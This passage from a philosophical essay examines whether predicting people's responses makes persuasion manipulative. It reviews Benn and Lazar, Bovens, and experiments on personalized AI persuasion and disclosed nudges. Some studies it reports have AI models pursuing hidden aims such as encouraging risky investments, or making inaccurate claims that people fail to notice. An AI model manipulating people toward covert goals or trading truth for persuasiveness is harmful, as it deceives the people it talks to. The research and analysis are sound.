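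A larger difficulty is that the neuroscientists either watch Jill or alter her brain, and the firm does neither. A closer test would have the neuroscientists use the scanner to choose which true facts about the candidates to tell her. In that case, people might think that Jill voted freely and still object to what the neuroscientists did.

### Whether likelier success makes manipulation worse

Accurate prediction might make manipulation worse, even if it doesn't turn honest influence into manipulation. Benn and Lazar argue that successful manipulation is a more serious wrong the more likely it was to succeed when the manipulator acted. They think manipulation undermines the victim's autonomy and shows disrespect by treating her as a subordinate. The effect on her autonomy is the same however likely success was, but they think a successful attempt that could have failed is less disrespectful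 than one that was certain to work.

Their argument reduces the opposite view to absurdity. To put numbers on it, suppose that a con man manipulates Beth, having had a 95% chance of success. He then tries to manipulate 25 other people, with a 4% chance of success each time. One of them, Bill, gives in, and the other 24 don't. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that likelihood makes no difference, so he wrongs Bill as seriously as Beth.
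2. A failed attempt to manipulate someone isn't much less wrong than a successful one.
3. So he wrongs each of the other 24 almost as seriously as he wrongs Bill, and therefore almost as seriously as Beth.
4. But the other 24 clearly have much weaker complaints than Beth.

Benn and Lazar conclude that he wrongs Bill much less seriously than Beth.

The second step is the weakest. Many people think success makes a big difference. For example, many think a drunk driver who kills someone has done something much worse than one who gets home safely, although others attribute the difference to luck and think it shouldn't count. Benn and Lazar's own account also gives them a reason to think success matters a lot, since a failed attempt doesn't normally change what its target decides.

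We can see how much depends on this step by scoring how wrong the attempt is out of ten. Let *a* be the damage to autonomy, which happens only if the attempt succeeds, and *d* the disrespect, which we assume for now doesn't depend on the chance of success.

| | *a* = 2, *d* = 8 | *a* = 8, *d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beth (success was likely) | 10 | 10 |
| Bill (success was unlikely) | 10 | 10 |
| Each of the other 24 | 8 | 2 |

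If the wrong is mostly disrespect, the other 24 have nearly as strong a complaint as Beth. That is hard to believe, and the obvious way to avoid that conclusion is to say that unlikely attempts are less disrespectful. But if the wrong is mostly damage to autonomy, the other 24 already have a much weaker complaint than Beth, and the argument gives no reason to think that likelihood matters.

Comparing only failed attempts avoids this problem. Suppose a man sends his sister a manipulative email that is 95% likely to work, and it fails only because she loses her phone. Someone else sends a crude email to thousands of strangers, with a 4% chance of fooling each one. The sister seems to have more to complain about than any stranger who deletes the crude email. This supports Benn and Lazar's conclusion, but her brother also studied her and betrayed her trust, and either could explain the difference.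 Even if his plan had only a 4% chance of working, she would still have good reason to be angrier than the strangers.

If Benn and Lazar are right, how disrespectful manipulation is depends on how likely the manipulator *thinks* he is to succeed. A firm that believed in a worthless model would therefore be as disrespectful as a firm with an accurate one. The manipulator also wouldn't have to know the target, since a trick that worked on nearly everybody would make success just as likely as a model of one person would.

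The relevant probability for Mara is the chance that the countdown changes what she does, not the 0.80 chance that she moves after receiving it. That chance is between 0.50 and 0.70. If Benn and Lazar are right, the firm wrongs her more seriously than if it had sent the countdown expecting it to change the decision of one customer in fifty.

The argument is only about how serious a manipulation is, because it starts from the con man, who is already manipulating people. A doctor who is 95% sure that an honest explanation will persuade her patient doesn't wrong him, and neither does a doctor who gives the same explanation with less confidence. The argument can therefore support a more serious charge against Alder's countdown, but it gives no reason to think that Birch's honest letter is manipulative.

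### Small effects on large groups

Benn and Lazar are more worried about what they call stochastic manipulation. This is influence that is unlikely to change what any particular person does but noticeably changes what a large group does.

Suppose that ten million people are going to vote, and one candidate is about to lose by 4,950,000 votes to 5,050,000. Her campaign sends everyone messages that have a 1% chance of changing each person's vote in her favour, after allowing for anyone they put off. (For simplicity, suppose everyone has the same chance, including people who already support her, so that the 1% is an average across all voters.) The net number of votes that change is

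10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000

so she wins by 5,050,000 to 4,950,000.

The campaign knows almost nothing about what any one voter will do, but it can be nearly certain about the total. If, for simplicity, 1% of voters change their votes and each does so independently, the standard deviation is

√(10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 315

and the number of changed votes will almost certainly be between 99,000 and 101,000. In practice voters also influence each other, and a message might fail with everybody at once, so a real campaign would be less certain. But nobody needs an accurate model of any individual to control a result in this way. A television advertisement could do it too, if it moved enough viewers. A better model would help only by increasing the average effect or reducing the number of people the campaign had to contact. (How much tailoring actually increases the effect is an empirical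 question.)

Benn and Lazar don't think stochastic manipulation gravely wrongs the individual voters. Each voter was unlikely to be swayed, and one vote almost never changes what happens to the person casting it. They object that it lets a small group of people influence a whole population, and that it takes advantage of people's failure to coordinate. One of their examples is the Prime badge on Amazon products. Each customer who follows it may benefit, but together they make Amazon more dominant and drive its competitors out of business.

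"Manipulation" seems like the wrong word for the Amazon example. If customers each benefit from the badge and understand what it offers, the harm can occur without anyone undermining their decision-making. The voters might not be manipulated either. If the campaign's messages honestly explained its policies, moving 100,000 votes would just be successful campaigning, even though the effect on the election would be the same.

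Benn and Lazar point out that influence can also do damage by making people suspicious of each other. They ask readers to imagine that some fellow citizens might be Cylons, the humanoid robots from *Battlestar Galactica* that a central controller can reprogram. People who believed this would find it hard to debate politics in good faith, even if there were hardly any Cylons. Similarly, if voters believe that advertisers control everyone else, they may stop trying to persuade each other, whether or not the ads work. The companies that run the ads are better placed than the public to know how well the ads work.

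### Unequal knowledge and unequal power

Benn and Lazar think a deeper problem is who controls the "means of prediction", a phrase they adapt from the legal scholar Julie Cohen. One person's data is worth almost nothing, but data from millions of people lets a company build models that produce large profits, new knowledge, and the power to decide how to use both. Users create this value but have almost no say in what happens to it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, Apple and Google held data about people's movements and contacts that governments could have used, and the companies' executives decided how to weigh privacy against public health.

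One way to apply this complaint to Mara is to use Benn and Lazar's definition of exploitation. Someone exploits another person if he intentionally uses a significant advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get her to agree to terms that she would never accept if they were more evenly matched. They apply this definition to the exchange of personal data for online services and conclude that companies exploit users as a group, but that individual users mostly have a weak complaint. They don't apply it to tailored messages, so using it for Mara's letters extends their argument.

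On this definition, whether the firm exploits Mara depends on the terms of the fund. If the fund is good and she would choose it even if she knew everything the firm knows, the firm doesn't exploit her, although it may manipulate her with the countdown. If the fund is poor and she would have refused it on equal terms, the firm exploits her as well. Birch doesn't exploit her by sending an honest letter if she would still accept the offer after learning all about Birch's model.

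A forecast matters more directly when the firm can set a different price for each customer. Suppose the firm would profit from charging anyone 0.5% a year. Its model predicts that Tom will pay no more than 0.5% and that Mara will accept 0.9%, so it offers them those fees. If each has $100,000 in the fund, Tom pays $500 a year and Mara pays $900. The firm states Mara's fee clearly, doesn't rush her, and doesn't suggest that everyone pays the same, so it is hard to say that the firm manipulates her. But she would refuse to pay 0.9% if she knew the firm would accept 0.5%, so by Benn and Lazar's definition the firm exploits her, and it does so by using its prediction of her response.

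The firm's advantage over Mara also depends on her alternatives. Benn and Lazar say that Google can be far more powerful than an engineer without exploiting her, because she can still bargain as an equal if she has good offers elsewhere. Likewise, if Mara could easily find several similar funds that charge 0.5%, the firm's model would give it little advantage over her.

Someone can also have too much power over people without exploiting or manipulating them. Benn and Lazar mention a display at Uber called "God View", which showed the location of everyone using an Uber. The company's founder turned it on as a party trick. The people on the screen had good reason to object, even if nobody used the information to influence them. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, similarly argue that a slave with a kind master isn't free, even if the master never interferes with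 him, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

This is the most plausible version of the control view, but having too much power over someone is different from manipulating her. A landlord, employer or government can have too much power over someone while being completely honest with her, and a person with almost no power can manipulate a friend by sulking.

Accurate prediction isn't enough to give a firm control over what Mara does. Suppose that her current fund also has a perfect model of her and wants her to stay. Each firm sends her the most persuasive honest letter it can, and she reads both. Both firms can predict what she will do, but the one that will lose her can't prevent it. Which firm loses depends on how Mara weighs the two letters. The first firm's control in the earlier example came partly from being the only one writing to her.

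## Whether knowing more about a person makes persuasion stronger

The argument about control assumed a perfect model, and the gain of 15 percentage points from a personal example in Mara's case was invented. Experiments with real people have mostly found that personal information adds much less. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on personalized AI persuasion mixed, with gains of about 3 percentage points in some studies and small or null effects in others.

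Most of these experiments measure attitudes, not actions. Participants rate how much they agree with a statement from 0 to 100, someone tries to persuade them, and they rate it again. A gain of 3 points means their average agreement ended up 3 points higher than a comparison group's, not that 3 more people in 100 changed sides.

Having data about a person is different from predicting her response, and both are different from using that prediction to choose a message. A firm might know Mara's age, job and politics but not which letter would persuade her. It might also predict her response to every letter accurately, then send all its customers the same one. Critics of prediction mostly have in mind a firm that does all three, but most experiments have varied only the data.

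### Early experiments

In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook advertisements matched to users' extraversion or openness led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. Critics objected that Facebook's software selected which users saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In 2024, Matz and other colleagues found that messages written by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could also be more persuasive when they matched a person's psychological traits.

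*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found a different result with OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The model's political messages changed people's minds, but tailoring them to the reader's demographic attributes made them no more persuasive, and using more attributes didn't help. One possible reason is that the best argument for a policy is much the same for everybody. Another is that GPT-4 represented different groups' beliefs inaccurately. Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into the result. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) agreed that it didn't show personalization to be ineffective, and said that later models might do better.

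### Debates with GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use this information to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

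The table compares three kinds of opponent with a human who had no personal data. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
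| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The last row became the headline result, but it compares GPT-4 with data to a human without data, which changes two things at once. To isolate the effect of the data, we can compare GPT-4 with and without it. GPT-4's odds were about 49% higher with the data (1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49).

In the original article, this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04). In an *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. So the data may have helped GPT-4 a good deal, but the experiment can't rule out that it made no difference.

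Human opponents did no better when they had the same data, so having the data isn't enough to make someone more persuasive. It's also hard to tell how GPT-4 used the data, because its writing was very similar with and without it on the features Salvi and colleagues measured, such as analytical wording and pronoun use. They didn't test whether GPT-4 could predict how anyone would respond.

### What made AI more persuasive in larger experiments

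A much bigger project found a real but tiny benefit from personal information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most of them talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinion on a political issue.

The researchers personalized these conversations by telling the AI what the person thought at the start and why, training it on conversations that included personal information, or using personal information to help select its replies. For the last two methods, the information also included age, education, party, ideology and trust in AI. Personalization increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. An average gain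 of 3 points is therefore very unlikely for these methods and topics.

Other changes made much more difference:

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal information | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect, with leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
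| Choosing replies by predicted effect, with open models | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Hackenburg and colleagues tested a method very close to what Alder does with its letters, choosing replies by their predicted effect. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 possible replies, the trained model scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

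A simple formula shows why the gain can be large for one AI and small for another. Suppose that the true effects of the possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and that the correlation between predicted and true effects is *r*. Picking the highest-scoring of *k* replies then gains, on average,

gain = *r* × *σ* × *m*

where *m* is the average value of the highest of *k* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 12 replies, *m* is about 1.63. If *r* = 0.5 and *σ* = 1 point, each choice gains about 0.8 points. If the replies are so alike that *σ* is only 0.25 points, the same forecaster gains about 0.2. Hackenburg and colleagues think this may be why commercial models benefited less, since their replies probably varied less. They also had the forecaster choose only among replies that followed the same strategy, and expect that it could gain more by choosing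 between strategies as well.

A reply may score highly because it would persuade nearly anyone, so these gains don't show that the forecaster's predictions were specific to each person. Comparing results with and without personal information is a better test. The researchers gave the forecaster this information in about half of the conversations, and it added less than 1 point. However, even without a profile, the forecaster had some information about each person from what they had said so far.

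### Persuading people without knowing much about them

AI can be very persuasive without a profile of the person it is talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still changed people's attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. People who could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children also gave 14.7 pence more on average after talking to AI than after talking to a professional canvasser.

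These experiments didn't compare AI with and without personal data, but AI's advantage over the debaters seems to have come from how much information it gave. AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters given extra coaching (difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

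Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a person who hears more claims is more likely to hear the argument that appeals to her most. If so, an influencer can make up for poor predictions by saying more, like a firm that sends all three letters to every saver, planner and worrier. But the experiments can't distinguish this explanation from two others, that each claim adds a little persuasion or that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

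Paying attention to the individual didn't obviously help the human persuaders either. They reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, but the persuaders chose their own approach, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. The persuaders were also chatting online with strangers. A friend or family doctor, who knows the person far better, might do better than AI.

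Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. This drop may not matter much to a firm like Mara's, which needs her to stay persuaded only until she signs.

### How accurately AI can predict a response

An influencer who chooses words by their predicted effect needs accurate predictions. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in the US and UK to discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4o a hidden aim, such as encouraging risky investments. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four language models then predicted each person's second rating from the first rating and the finished conversation.

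The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models could therefore predict to some extent who would change more, but they were bad at predicting how much. People's ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, so predicting no change for everyone, without reading the conversations, would have given an average error of 15.7 points. The average error was 14.3 points for GPT-4o, 15.6 for DeepSeek-V3.1, 15.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 16.6 for Llama 3.1, so two of the four models did worse than a prediction of no change.

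The models did little better when given a profile of the person, which included her age, job, income, personality scores and moral values. GPT-4o's correlation fell from 0.460 to 0.453, and only DeepSeek's improved noticeably, from 0.384 to 0.424.

These models also had an advantage over any real influencer, because they could read the person's replies before making a prediction. Mara's firm, for example, has to predict her response before it writes to her. But nobody had trained the models for this task, and newer or specially trained ones could well be more accurate.

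Even a higher correlation wouldn't necessarily help the firm choose a letter. Shen and colleagues compared predictions for different people who had had different conversations, but the firm needs to compare different letters to the same person. A model might correctly predict that Tom is easier to persuade than Mara but fail to predict which letter would work better on either of them. In the formula for choosing replies, *r* measures accuracy across messages for one person, so we can't substitute 0.46 for it.

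In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate specific individuals. They gave language models transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had the models answer a social survey as each person would. The models matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. These simulated answers are mostly forecasts of what people will say when nobody is trying to persuade them, like Mara's 0.30 chance of moving unprompted.

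High accuracy can also be misleading. In 2025, Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared people with AI simulations of them in 19 studies. The simulations were about 75% accurate, but their answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's own. This can happen because many people answer alike, so a guess at the typical answer is often nearly right for any one person.

The table shows what each of the main experiments tested directly.

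| Experiment | Effect of having personal data | Accuracy of predicted responses | Effect of choosing messages by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Salvi and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Only indirectly | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | No |
| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, on predictions | Yes | No |

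### Large effects on a few people

A small average can hide a large effect on a small minority. Suppose that personalization makes 2 people in 100 change their attitude by an extra 21.5 points and makes no difference to the other 98. The average gain is

0.02 × 21.5 = 0.43 points

which is what Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025. Their average would be the same if everybody had changed by an extra 0.43 points. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who thinks prediction is dangerous because it finds the few people whom a message can really move.

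Looking at how widely people's responses vary wouldn't reveal the 2 in 100. If changes in attitude have a standard deviation of 22 points, roughly as in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, these people would increase it only to

√(22² + 0.02 × 0.98 × 21.5²) ≈ 22.2

Even with 10,000 people in each group, chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.2. Comparing men with women, or left with right, would help only if the susceptible people were concentrated in one of those groups. In the 2026 experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points in the subgroups where it was statistically significant. But these figures were averages over large groups, and the experiments didn't involve personalization.

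In a better design, researchers would first use one experiment to build a model that predicts who responds most to personalized messages. They would then recruit new people, select those the model predicts are susceptible, and randomly give them either personalized or generic messages. Suppose 20% of the people selected are truly susceptible, compared with 2% of people in general. The average gain among those selected would be 4.3 points, and researchers would need about 410 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. To have the same chance of detecting the average gain of 0.43 points among people in general, they would need about 41,000 in each group.

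To find out whether the gain came from knowing the person, they could randomly assign each participant one of four messages:

- the one that works best on average;
- one by a persuader who has her data but no forecasts;
- the one with the highest predicted effect on her;
- the one with the highest predicted effect on some other participant.

If the message a forecaster chooses for a person persuades them much more than one chosen for somebody else, the forecaster has learned something about that person, not just how to recognise good messages. Researchers would need to repeat this comparison with each person on several topics, because a single conversation can't show whether someone is generally easy to influence or just happened to change their mind that day.

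Such a study would involve building the tool a manipulative firm would want. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, doesn't allow researchers to share most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because somebody could use them to train more persuasive AI.

### What the results mean for the arguments about prediction

The view that a forecast is only knowledge doesn't depend on these results, because Ana's fair comparison is honest however good her model is. The experiments suggest that just having a profile of someone gives an influencer less power than many people assume.

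The results count against the boldest claims that prediction finds hidden weaknesses, such as Cambridge Analytica's. They have much less bearing on Mara's countdown. The AI systems mostly had people's demographics, personalities and opinions, and used them to argue about politics or give advice. None of them waited until someone was exhausted. People who volunteer for paid surveys may also be less vulnerable than the people a manipulative firm would look for.

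The experiments give better evidence about choosing words by their predicted effect instead of by reasons. When Hackenburg and colleagues let a forecaster choose the open models' replies, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had told the AI to be less truthful. Telling AI to use facts and evidence sometimes reduced accuracy much more. With the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. In the 2026 experiments, people hardly noticed inaccurate claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

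But the false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it became no more persuasive. An AI that followed Birch's rule might therefore lose very little by leaving out false claims, and much less than Birch lost in the invented example, provided it could find true ones to replace them.

The view that accurate prediction gives control over individuals has the least support. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with how much people changed, so they accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (0.46² ≈ 0.21), even though it had read the whole conversation. A firm that predicted no better than this couldn't decide what Mara does. Benn and Lazar's worry about small effects on large populations is more realistic, because it doesn't depend on predicting each person accurately. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with AI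 changed attitudes by about 9 points on average, and personal information added less than half a point. So anyone worried about power over a whole population should probably care more about who can get persuasive AI into millions of conversations than about who has the most detailed profiles.

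## Whether disclosure or consent removes the objection

Mara's firm could print a line above the countdown: "We sent this tonight because our records suggest you've had a bad day." If the countdown was wrong only because part of it was hidden from her, this line should fix the problem. Susser and colleagues would presumably say that the firm was now pressuring her openly, not manipulating her.

Disclosure makes much less difference on the other views. People who think a forecast is only knowledge never thought the firm had to disclose it. Alder could tell every customer that it sends whatever works and still not care whether they have a reason to move. And if a firm always knows which honest letter will get a customer to move, it still decides whether she moves, even if each letter explains why she received it.

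Disclosure might still make Alder's conduct less serious. An adviser who picks funds for the commission he earns has less trust to abuse if his client knows he does this. Jongepier and Klenk treat opacity as an "aggravating factor" in online manipulation. That fits this case, because an act can be wrong without aggravating factors.

### Facts that would weaken the influence

Benn and Lazar suggest a test that doesn't depend on any definition of manipulation. They think influence can be wrong when the influencer conceals a fact that might make the influence less effective if the target knew it. Tailoring often involves such facts. A customer might resist an advertisement if she knew the company was pitching the same product to someone else in a conflicting way, or was using a profile of the sales tactics that work on her. She might also be less likely to click if she knew the company had picked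 her because her frequent use of smart scales suggested she was dieting.

This test is too strict about honest messages. Suppose Birch sends the personal example, including the exit charge, to Iris, a customer who can't stand personalized letters. Her probability of moving is 0.45 if she gets the letter and 0.30 if she hears nothing. If a footnote said that Birch had chosen the example to suit her, she would throw the letter away, and the probability would stay at 0.30. Birch has therefore concealed a fact that would have weakened its influence, but that fact has no bearing on whether she should move. Parents often do this. A father who knows that his daughter rejects any advice she thinks he has rehearsed may mention a good argument in passing, without telling her how long he spent planning it.

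The obvious repair is to count only facts that *should* weaken the influence. Tailoring is sometimes one of them. Suppose a new fund is equally likely to be good or poor. In any year, a good fund beats Mara's current one with probability 0.6 and a poor fund does so with probability 0.2. If the firm shows her one year picked at random, and the new fund won that year, the probability that it is good rises to

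(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

But suppose the firm searched ten years of results for a winning year that would appeal to Mara. A good fund almost certainly has at least one winning year in ten, and a poor fund has one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, so the example raises the probability that the fund is good only to about 0.53. Mara therefore needs to know how the firm chose the year, but not how Birch chose its example about fees, because she can check that sum herself.

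Open pressure causes the opposite problem. If Mara reads the line about her bad day and still moves with probability 0.80, the firm has concealed nothing that would have weakened the countdown's effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a related but narrower condition from the philosopher Alan Strudler. He thinks it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events has the desired effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The table applies both conditions to Iris and Mara, each of whom would move with probability 0.30 if she heard nothing.

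| | Chance of moving if not told | Chance of moving if told | Does telling her weaken it? | Does it work only because she is unaware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest example sent to Iris | 0.45 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| Countdown, if Mara gives in regardless | 0.80 | 0.80 | No | No |
| Countdown, if Mara partly resists | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes | No |

By both conditions, the honest letter is suspect and the countdown that Mara can't resist is not, which seems backwards. Benn and Lazar can still object to the countdown, because they deny that manipulation must be covert. They point out that many weaknesses affect people just as much when people know about them.

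### Whether a watchful person could notice

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, proposes a different condition. He imagines a government that fights obesity by splicing subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. The government could announce that it uses subliminal images, which Bovens calls type transparency, but viewers still couldn't tell when they were seeing one. In a cafeteria that puts fruit first, anyone who pays attention can notice the order and work out the reason for it. Bovens calls this in-principle token transparency, and it doesn't require a sign explaining the arrangement. He thinks nudges should have it so that anyone who wants to can catch the government overstepping its mandate.

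This condition works better for Iris's letter. She can see that the example matches her career and guess that Birch chose it for that reason, so Birch doesn't have to tell her.

The original countdown fails because a watchful customer can see the clock but not why it started that night. In this respect, personal timing is closer to a subliminal image than to a bowl of fruit. Even if the customer and Tom compared dates and found that their countdowns had come on different nights, they wouldn't know why.

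The countdown passes the transparency test once the firm adds its line about the bad day. Bovens might still object to it, because he treats transparency as one consideration among several. He worries more about nudges that move people away from what they want overall, and he also worries that people will come to depend on nudges and lose the habit of running their own lives.

A firm that found its message by trial and error may be unable to explain its tailoring. It could honestly tell Mara only that this version did well with people like her, so she would know to be careful without knowing what to look out for.

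Even a full explanation may not tell her how to correct for the influence. Bovens discusses people who happily add an expensive radio to a new car, but would never spend that much on the same radio a day later. When someone points out the inconsistency, they try to correct it, but they could do so either by refusing the radio on the first day or by buying it on the second.

### Experiments on disclosed nudges

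Bovens wrote that these techniques "work best in the dark", and researchers have since tested this. In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. (The article gives the number of participants as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) The form came with an answer already ticked for each of five treatments, such as dialysis. The ticked answer was chosen at random to favour either comfort or prolonging life. Some people learned about the ticked answers beforehand and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

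| | Chose comfort when it was already ticked | Chose comfort when prolonging life was already ticked | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

Loewenstein and colleagues emphasize that the effect persisted despite disclosure, but it was 43% smaller when people knew beforehand. That drop would make the undisclosed version suspect by Benn and Lazar's test. But the drop may not be entirely due to people noticing the influence. The disclosure also revealed that other participants got the opposite answers ticked, so nobody who read it could take the ticked answers as expert advice.

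Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, ran a laboratory experiment in which a default amount encouraged people to contribute real money to reducing carbon emissions. The default raised contributions, and its effect didn't change significantly when participants were told that it might influence them, what it was for, or both. In an earlier version of the paper (2016), the researchers had called the findings on disclosing the default's possible influence "somewhat inconclusive".

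Michaelsen (2024) reviewed the research on disclosing nudges in *Transparency and nudging* and found that disclosure almost never made them less effective. In one exception, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when the nudge was disclosed. In a few other experiments, disclosure made people more likely to go along with the nudge.

These results are weaker than they look, because many participants don't absorb the disclosure. Michaelsen reports that in several studies, about half of participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about it. In a pair of studies from 2023, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without a disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it with one. If noticing a default stopped it from working altogether, it would work on about 67% of people without a disclosure and 40% with one, so it would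 keep about 60% of its effect (0.40 / 0.67). An experimenter could easily conclude that defaults survive disclosure even though they had failed on everyone who noticed them. Michaelsen does mention some indications that people who notice a nudge act much like those who don't.

Another reason for caution is that in many of the experiments, the nudge encouraged people to do the researcher a favour, such as answering extra questions without pay, and participants often depended on the researcher to approve their work. The stakes were also usually tiny, though the default in Bruns and colleagues' experiment would have cost participants €8 of a €10 fee.

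### Warnings about targeted messages

Nearly all of these nudges were the same for everyone in a group. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested something closer to Mara's case in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025). They recruited people who scored very high or very low on openness to experience, a personality trait, and showed each of them 15 political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK. Ten suited the person's level of openness, and five of those ten came with a pop-up warning. In the last two studies, the warning said that the advertisement appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably the result of psychological microtargeting. Participants rated the persuasiveness of each advertisement on a five-point scale.

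| | First study (666 people) | Second study (432 people) | Third study (669 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of targeted advertisements, in points | 0.215 | 0.149 | 0.171 |
| How much the warning reduced ratings, in points | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| Share of the advantage that the warning removed | 12% | 22% | 37% |

Only the third reduction was statistically significant, and barely (P = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings had no meaningful effect. That goes a bit too far, because they counted any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, which is 59% to 85% of the advantage the warnings were supposed to remove. Their results show that most of the advantage probably survived in the first study, but whether most of it survived in the third is fairly uncertain.

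The experiments also measured what people thought of the advertisements, not whether anyone changed their mind or clicked. A person might rate an advertisement as persuasive because the warning told her that it suited her. And participants knew that their personality scores came from their own survey answers, which people mind less than a company tracking them across websites.

How people respond to disclosure seems to depend on where the data came from and whether they trust the platform. In 2019, Tami Kim, Kate Barasz and Leslie John reported that advertisements became less effective when people learned that a company had used information from other websites or had inferred things about them that they had not told it. They also reported that when people trusted the platform and found the use of their data acceptable, disclosing that use made the advertisements more effective.

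Any test based on how people would react to the truth has two problems. Benn and Lazar thought people would very likely refuse to go along with an advertisement if they knew it used a profile of their susceptibilities, but the people in Carrella's studies were mostly unconcerned. A trusted company would also pass the test more easily than a distrusted one that did the same thing, even though abusing someone's trust usually makes manipulation worse.

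*To follow or not to follow the herd?* (Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, 2021) argues, more optimistically, that if people keep following a nudge when they know how it works, this signals that they don't object to the choice. That is plausible for someone who reads a sign about the fruit and takes an apple anyway, but much less so for Mara at midnight, who may object strongly and be too tired to act on it.

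Asking Mara again when she has recovered would be more informative. The firm could explain the timing to her the next morning and let her cancel free of charge. If she still wanted to move, she would have less to complain about. This check is still imperfect, because the ticked answers in the advance directives still affected what people chose on a blank form.

### Asking for the countdown

Now suppose Mara wants to pay an extra $200 a month into her pension, and knows she tends to skip the payment when she has had a bad day. She asks an app to send her a countdown on those nights, urging her to confirm the payment before midnight. The app predicts her response as accurately as the firm did and uses the same weakness.

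Most people would see nothing wrong with this. Bovens sees little wrong with someone rearranging her own fridge so that she will reach for the carrots, or choosing a partner who will do it for her. He adds that picking the carrots because they are in front still isn't an autonomous action, even though deciding to put them there was. By the same reasoning, Mara's request doesn't make a ticking clock a good reason to save. She already had her reasons, and she is using the clock to make herself act on them.

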